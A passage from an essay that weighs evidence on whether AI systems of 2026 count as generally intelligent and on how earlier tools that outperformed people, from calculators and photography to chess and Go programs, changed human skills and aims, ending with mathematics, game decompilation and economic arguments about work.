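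Perception remains a weak point. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 short questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. It includes only questions that three people independently answered correctly and that no one could answer from the text alone. Eight models each had three attempts at every question, and one correct answer was enough. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 65.6%. It scored 83.4% on telling fine details apart but only 27.5% on counting, which was still the highest counting score.

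People score 100% because Su and colleagues dropped every question that people got wrong. They also removed questions that models had already mastered, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 27.5% is not the rate at which it counts correctly in everyday pictures. The result does show that Astra fails, even with three attempts, on many counting problems that people find easy, which is a real gap in this one ability. Scores are rising, since OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10.7% on the same questions. Su and colleagues did not test Astra.

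None of these studies followed a system through a whole paid job, with a client, changing instructions and responsibility for the outcome. The closest evidence is the four-ability extension of Epoch's index, which used sparse data and put the best models about level with skilled generalists on long software and freelance projects. Mollick's definition leaves out most jobs, because they involve more than using a computer.

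### Definitions and facts

Much of the disagreement comes from writers defining general intelligence differently, and under some of their definitions, new results would settle little.

| Source | What it takes to be general | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Enough breadth and depth, compared with individual people | Yes | Failure across whole domains |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Flexible, reliable success in new environments | No | Steady success at unfamiliar work with little human help |
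| Mollick | Matching most experts at most intellectual work on a computer | Almost | Better taste and judgement |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | A broad enough range of goals and environments | A matter of degree | Results from many kinds of task |
| *Turing cycles* | No single thing | Yes and no | A more specific question |
| Feser | Forming concepts and reasoning with them | No | No performance, however good |
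| Vannacci | Behaviour that the known mechanism can't explain | Not established | Evidence that prediction of text is not enough |

Chen and colleagues disagree with Quattrociocchi and colleagues about a matter of fact, namely how well models do at unfamiliar work. Both would count success at such work as evidence of generality. The results since February favour Chen and colleagues on this point. The best score on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months, and Fable worked out, without instructions, how to reprogram a keyboard.

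Quattrociocchi and colleagues still have a reasonable argument about reliability. OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, and Fable relied on Mollick to notice that its course was dull. How much this matters depends on how much help a system can have and still count as general. We would not say that a person lacks general intelligence because they do good work only after someone else has spotted the problems. Such a person can be a useful junior colleague, though they would not be ready to run the business alone.

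## How tools that outperformed people changed human purposes

When a tool becomes better than people at a task, its effect on them depends on why they were doing the task. Someone who washes clothes by hand only to have clean clothes loses nothing by buying a washing machine, because the aim stays the same. A tool can change which skills people value, as when the typewriter made clear handwriting less important in offices. It can also change people's aims, when they give up on a goal or take up one that used to be out of reach. The same tool can affect different people in all these ways, so saying that they "adapted" to it is too simple.

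### Calculation

"Computer" was a job title long before it was the name of a machine. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to produce an enormous collection of mathematical tables by dividing the work among three groups. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a slightly larger group turned them into worksheets, and 60 to 80 people filled in the worksheets by adding and subtracting. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines, wrote in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) that nine-tenths of the people filling in the worksheets knew no other arithmetic, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than those who did. De Prony had made their job narrow enough for a machine well before anyone could build one.

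David Alan Grier's history *When Computers Were Human* (2005) follows the occupation of human computer to its end. One work-relief project in New York, begun in 1938, grew to about 450 human computers. During the Second World War, the US Army needed firing tables for its guns, and a skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to work out one 60-second trajectory. ENIAC, the electronic computer the Army unveiled in 1946, took 30 seconds, 2,400 times as fast.

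Electronic computers mostly changed the means of calculation rather than its purpose. The Army wanted firing tables regardless of who calculated them. But the computers also made some skills more valuable and others less. Six women who had calculated trajectories by hand became ENIAC's first programmers, because somebody had to break each problem into steps the machine could follow. Careful checking also remained valuable for a while. Before John Glenn orbited the Earth in 1962, NASA's Katherine Johnson spent a day and a half confirming the electronic computer's figures on a desk calculator, according to Margot Lee Shetterly's *Hidden Figures* (2016).

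Machine calculation also made new aims practical. In 1922 the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson estimated that it would take 64,000 human computers to calculate the world's weather as fast as it happened, and no one attempted it. In 1950 a team used the electronic computer ENIAC to make a 24-hour forecast in about 24 hours, and forecasting by calculation soon became routine.

Schools taught arithmetic so that children would be able to do it, and a calculator that gives the right answer doesn't by itself give a child that ability. When pocket calculators became cheap in the 1970s, many parents and teachers feared that children would stop learning.

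*Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) combined the results of 79 research reports. Using calculators alongside ordinary teaching appeared to improve the average student's pencil-and-paper skills in every grade except the fourth, where sustained use seemed to hold them back. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels in Precollege Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2003) combined 54 studies. Students improved at calculation and problem solving when they used calculators in lessons and in tests. When the tests did not allow calculators, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no case in which calculators had hindered students' skills.

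The tests taken without calculators are more informative, since a calculator helps on a test that allows it. Their results suggest that the fears about calculators were mostly wrong. However, the students in these studies were still taught arithmetic, so the results don't show what would happen to someone who had a calculator and never learned to do without one.

Schools changed which skills they valued. In 1980 the main American association of mathematics teachers called for school mathematics to focus on problem solving and for students in every grade to use calculators. Tables of logarithms disappeared from classrooms with little regret.

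### Tools that leave people more able, or less

In *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), David Krakauer, a complexity scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, distinguishes tools by how they affect people's ability to do a task without them. Using a complementary tool leaves people better at the task even when the tool is gone. His main example is the abacus, whose expert users eventually stop needing the physical beads because they can picture an abacus and move its beads in their minds. A competitive tool does the task for its users and leaves them no better at it, or worse, when they lose the tool. Krakauer puts pocket calculators and satellite navigation in this group.

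*Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (2016), by David Barner and colleagues, reports a three-year randomised trial with 204 schoolchildren in India. Children who learned to use a mental abacus did better at arithmetic than the control group, but their working memory and other basic abilities did not improve. This suggests that even a complementary tool may strengthen only the skill it was made for.

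The evidence on navigation is weaker. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Three years later, they retested only 13 of the drivers and found that heavier GPS use was associated with a steeper decline in spatial memory.

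The calculator fits Krakauer's scheme less well than he suggests, since students who used one alongside ordinary lessons mostly kept their skills. Whether a tool is complementary seems to depend on how people use it as well as on what it is. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a language model, in an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 while practising mathematics scored 48% higher than the control group during practice, but 17% lower on a later exam without the model. Students whose version gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers scored 127% higher during practice and about the same as the control group on the exam.

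The model was the same in both groups, and only its instructions differed. If a person's aim includes being able to do the task themselves, a tool that improves the result can still defeat that aim.

### Painting after photography

In 1839, the French painter Paul Delaroche wrote a note in support of photography, praising it as a great help to artists. Popular histories often say that he saw an early photograph that year and declared that painting was dead, but the remark seems to have reached print only in the 1870s, long after his death.

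Photography almost wiped out one kind of painting, the miniature portrait. In *Photography and Society* (1974), the photographer and historian Gisèle Freund gives figures for Marseille. In about 1850 the city had four or five miniature painters, only a couple of whom were known to produce as many as 50 portraits a year. A few years later it had 40 to 50 photographers, each making 1,000 to 1,200 pictures a year. Even at 50 portraits each, the painters would have made at most 250 a year, while the photographers made at least 40,000. The photographers must have served mostly people who had never bought a portrait before.

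Those customers already wanted a likeness they could afford, and the camera was a better way to get one. It also changed the value of the painters' skills. Many of the painters became photographers. Walter Benjamin wrote in 1931 that most had done so by 1840, though Freund's figures suggest that it took longer in Marseille.

The more famous claim, that cameras changed what painters aimed to do, has several problems. It holds that once cameras could record how things look, painters turned to things a camera could not do, first Impressionism and eventually abstract art. But realistic painting flourished for decades after 1839. The Impressionists cared a great deal about colour, which early photographs lacked, so they were not giving up something photography already did. Portable tubes of paint, Japanese prints and a growing number of private dealers also influenced how they painted. The curator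 Peter Galassi argued in *Before Photography* (1981) that some painters had adopted casual, cropped views of ordinary scenes before the camera existed, so the influence ran partly from painting to photography.

Photography probably influenced painters' aims. Aaron Scharf's *Art and Photography* (1968) documents many painters who worked from photographs or borrowed their unusual framing. But photography was one influence among several, and its effect on painters' aims is the least certain part of the story. The case is therefore weak evidence that people find higher purposes when a machine takes over the lower ones.

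### Chess and Go

People kept playing chess after machines surpassed them in 1997. The website Chess.com reached 100 million registered members in December 2022, though some people have more than one account, and the pandemic and a popular television series account for much of the growth. Most players wanted to beat their opponent or improve their own game rather than find the best possible moves, and stronger machines didn't prevent them from doing so.

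Chess computers changed which skills were worth having. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov with both players allowed to consult a computer. Kasparov recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3. The machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. In 2005 two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were unusually good at deciding what to analyze with the programs and when to rely on the results.

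The economist Tyler Cowen used teams of people and chess programs as a model for future work in *Average Is Over* (2013). But people had less to add as the programs improved. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, allows computer help, and the great majority of games in its recent world championship finals have been draws. Ordinary tournaments ban such help and search players for hidden devices, which is partly why competitive chess has stayed lively.

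Go offers better data on how the machine affected human play. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. Human moves improved markedly after AlphaGo's victories in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried in the same position, and these new moves became better on average.

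Because a program did the scoring, a professional who memorised a program's openings would score well without understanding them. The rise in novel moves suggests that players did more than repeat memorised openings, since a memorised opening eventually ends or stops being novel. By Krakauer's standard, Go programs have been complementary tools for professionals, who play better than before and play their official games without the programs.

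Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, retired in 2019 at 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even the best player in the world was no longer at the top, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also been in a dispute with the Korean Go association, so the machine may not have been the only reason. But his explanation makes sense, because he had been trying to play better Go than anyone or anything, and AlphaGo made that impossible, though players who were trying to win tournaments could carry on.

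### Mathematicians in 2026

In *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, Howlett (2026) reports that one mathematician compared the Navier–Stokes announcement of September 2026 to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. The comparison is only partly apt, because people outside mathematics needed mathematicians to prove theorems, and universities paid them to do it, whereas nobody outside chess had needed chess players to find good moves.

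A week later, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that he expected to prove any future theorems for enjoyment or edification, not because anyone needed him to. He also no longer knew what to tell graduate students about their careers. In the same month, Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for the start-up Axiom Math, told about 150 people at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that the audience responded with anger and frustration.

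On October 6, OpenAI released 372 more results. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even good approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to compute. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had been working towards a proof since about 2009. Her first reaction, which Aaronson published in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), was that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She also thought there was a lot to learn from it.

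Moshkovitz then spent weeks on the proof with GPT-6 Astra and other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. In November she explained its main ideas in a three-hour lecture to nearly 200 people. This kind of work is becoming common. After a start-up used Claude to prove a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made in 2009, four researchers soon wrote an explanation of the proof for other people, as Aaronson noted in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026). Three computer scientists who published a faster way to find the minimum-weight network connecting a set of points credited GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas. They said, in a passage Aaronson quotes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), that they verified the work and then simplified and clarified it.

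Whether AI has taken over a means or destroyed an aim in mathematics depends on what mathematicians were trying to do. Fields medalist William Thurston, quoted in Boston Review, held that what mathematicians accomplish is to advance human understanding of mathematics. Emily Riehl told Science Friday that mathematicians would not be satisfied with an oracle that only identified which theorems were true. On this view, a proof is a means to understanding, so an unreadable proof achieves only part of its purpose.

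Several proposals would change which skills count in mathematics without changing its aim. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want the profession to move from an "ownership culture" based on priority and lists of publications towards understanding, judgment and communication. They suggest that universities rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when hiring, and less on papers alone. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Terence Tao suggested giving more credit for checking results and explaining them clearly.

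Many mathematicians wanted to be the first to prove something, which they cannot do if a machine proves it before them. Aaronson was satisfied that his conjecture was true but disappointed that people had not proved it, which he thinks they probably would have done with a few more years. Some graduate students had built their whole research programmes around the conjecture. *The summer AI ate math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in July Tao had already described "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" and asked the audience to consider why they did mathematics.

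The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release, objecting that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson replied that anyone may solve mathematical problems, that leaving them unsolved would serve mathematicians' careers more than the public, and that nobody could enforce a rule against solving them. This convincingly answers the demand that companies hold back, but it doesn't show that mathematicians have lost nothing, and Aaronson doesn't claim that it does.

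The race for results could also damage the pursuit of understanding. After the dispute over who had influenced OpenAI's proof, Tao warned that even a rumour of progress on a big problem could now draw a huge AI effort to it before the original project had time to develop. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* quotes his fear that mathematicians would stop sharing promising directions with each other. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports a more basic worry that Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, had in April, that mathematicians would lose direct experience of understanding. Such a loss would make AI a competitive tool in Krakauer's sense. Moshkovitz used AI as a complementary tool, but she took several weeks to understand one proof, and OpenAI had released 372 results in a day.

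### The end of decomp.dev

Video-game decompilation means reconstructing a game's source code, which programmers can read and edit, from the finished program. Hobbyists do it to run old games on new machines or to modify them. It used to be "brutally difficult", a phrase quoted in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), but AI now does it with little trouble. A common goal is code that compiles into exactly the original program, so an AI system can check its work automatically, much as it can with Lean in mathematics.

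Volunteers decompiling video games tracked their progress on decomp.dev. In October 2026 its operator, Luke Street, announced that it would close. His reasons were low-effort AI contributions and people making their own copies of existing projects, according to *KI-Müll zwingt decomp.dev zum Herunterfahren* (Adam, 2026). In the announcement he complained that AI had "broken the community aspect", according to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026). *Decomp Hub Closes Due To AI, Mourns Sense Of Community* (Kotzer, 2026) mentions "drive-by contributions". By late October the site's public index was off, but there were plans to keep its records of existing projects, according to Radar Digital's *AI game ports divide preservation communities* (2026).

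People who only want to play or modify old games now have a better way to do it, but for at least some of the volunteers, working on a hard problem together was part of the aim. One operator's decision shows that a better tool can undermine an activity people do for fun, though it doesn't show how most of the volunteers felt.

Chess differs in two ways from open projects such as reconstructing a video game's code. A chess tournament can exclude computers, while an open project must sort through whatever strangers submit, and AI has made submitting work nearly effortless. Also, chess players can always play another game, but once someone has reconstructed a video game's code, there is little reason to do it again. The same is true of open problems in mathematics, because a proof can be discovered for the first time only once, though students often work out known proofs without looking them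 up.

### The argument from history

Those who expect people to cope well with more general machines often appeal to cases like these. Their argument can be put as follows:

1. Earlier tools outdid people only in particular respects.
2. People then kept the activity for its own sake, or moved to something the tool could not do.
3. So people will do one or the other as AI outdoes them at more things.

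Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes a prediction the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made in 2014. Calculations that once counted as research stopped counting once computers could do them, and mathematicians moved on. Ellenberg expected mathematicians to reclassify any research that machines took over as "computation" and move on again, unless machines completely surpassed people's mental powers.

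The argument is weakest at that exception, because people can move to work the tool can't do only if such work exists and they can learn it before the tool improves. This was possible with each earlier tool because its capability was narrow. An adding machine couldn't write its own instructions, so human computers could become programmers. People can rely on this option much less when one system does both the old work and the new.

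| Work the tool took over | What people moved to | Whether AI could do the new work by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating tables by hand | Programming | Much of it |
| Long arithmetic in school | Choosing a method and solving problems | Yes, for school mathematics |
| Painting cheap portraits | Taking photographs | It can generate realistic pictures, but can't attend a wedding |
| Finding the best chess move | Teaching, commentary, playing other people | It can teach and comment, but can't be a human opponent |
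| Proving theorems | Explaining proofs and choosing problems | Partly, since it still explains its proofs badly |

More historical cases of the same kind would not repair the argument. If every past tool was narrow, even a hundred successful adjustments are evidence only about narrow tools. A machine that could also do most of the jobs people moved to would be a more relevant precedent, but there has been no such machine.

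Defenders can reply that the systems of 2026 are not general in that sense either. They are unreliable at long tasks and poor at counting objects in a picture, so people still have plenty of other work to move to. This is a fair point about the present, but it needs checking again with each new generation of models. New generations now appear every few months, while retraining for a new profession usually takes years.

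The economist David Autor gives the best-known defence of moving to other work in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). Most jobs combine several kinds of task, and when a machine does some of them cheaply, the others generally become more valuable. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, yet the number of bank tellers grew from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed over a third fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Tellers also spent more time advising and selling to customers.

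The cash machine could do only a small part of a teller's job and could not, for example, sell a mortgage. The number of tellers has since dropped to roughly 350,000, as customers have moved to banking on their phones, which can do much more of the job than a cash machine could. Autor's explanation explicitly depends on there being tasks that machines can't do. He thought many tasks would be hard to automate because people do them by judgment and common sense and can't state the rules they follow. That was a reasonable expectation in 2015, but language models have since learned to do many such tasks from examples, without anyone stating the rules. Autor also considered what would follow if machines made human labour superfluous, and thought the main economic problem would then be how to share the wealth.

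Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers machines that could substitute for people in nearly all work, and uses the horse as a historical case. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, so people kept more of them, but cars and tractors later replaced them. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s. A forecast based on how earlier technologies had affected demand for horses would have missed this decline.

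The comparison with horses shows that a tool that does a worker's whole job can have the opposite effect to one that does part of it. It doesn't predict what will happen to people, because they, unlike horses, can learn new trades, own machines and vote on how to tax them.

### Comparative advantage

Some economists reply that people would have useful work even if machines were better at everything. Their argument rests on the theory of comparative advantage, which compares how much of one thing each side gives up to produce another. Suppose a machine can translate 100 pages or write 20 lesson plans in an hour, and a person can translate 2 pages or write 1 plan. For each plan written, the machine translates 5 fewer pages and the person only 2 fewer. If the person switches from translating to writing a plan, the machine can write one plan fewer and translate 5 more pages. Together they produce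 the same number of plans and 3 more pages, so trade benefits both sides even though the machine is better at both jobs.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't guarantee a good wage. If anyone can rent another machine for $2 an hour, and it writes 20 lesson plans in that time, nobody will pay more than 10 cents for the one plan a person writes in an hour. If machines are scarce and rent for $1,000 an hour, the person could earn up to $50 an hour. The economics writer Noah Smith bases his optimism in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) on this kind of scarcity. He argues that computing power will always be limited, so it will be more profitable to reserve it for its most valuable uses and leave other work to people.

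This could happen, but it depends on people's work staying expensive to replace. By early 2026, a model already cost less than people on ARC Prize's first set of puzzles. Smith also accepts that demand from AI might raise the price of energy and other things people need, and suggests that governments could prevent this. Horses, too, must have had a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but that work wasn't worth the price of their feed.

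Even where comparative advantage leaves people with work at a decent wage, that work may not give them a purpose. A mathematician who wanted to prove theorems might find work writing lesson plans and take no comfort in it.

### Activities chosen for their own sake

The other half of the second premise, that people keep an activity for its own sake, depends much less on the tool being narrow. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that people should prepare for a world in which machines do nearly all useful work, and that a life centred on games could be a good one. He uses "game" in the broad sense of Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), which defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but accepts a rule against this for the sake of the challenge.

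A superior machine can't spoil an aim of this kind, because the player had already turned down an easier way to get the result. Cars, for example, have not made marathons pointless. Danaher's view therefore applies to general machines as well as narrow ones, and the history of chess supports it.

In his later book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom is more doubtful about how widely this applies. People do many leisure activities partly for their results. Someone who runs for their health, for example, would have less reason to run if a pill had the same effect. Bostrom thinks some purposes could still survive, such as artificial goals people set themselves and things that others want a particular person to do. A child may want to hear a bedtime story from a parent, for instance, even if a machine could tell a better one.

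Suits saw another difficulty in *The Grasshopper*, which imagines a utopia where machines can build any house and already hold the answer to every scientific question. A man who loves carpentry and another who loves research keep working until they realise that nobody needs their work and that they are only playing games. They then decide that their lives are not worth living. Lee Sedol's retirement and the anger at Berkeley partly resemble this reaction.

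Chess may be a poor guide to how mathematicians will feel when machines outperform them. Nearly all chess players are amateurs, who were never going to be the best in the world and never thought anyone needed their moves. Most research mathematicians are professionals, and many chose the work to find out things nobody knew. They can still do mathematics as Danaher recommends, but for many that would be a new aim, and someone would have to keep paying them while they pursued it.
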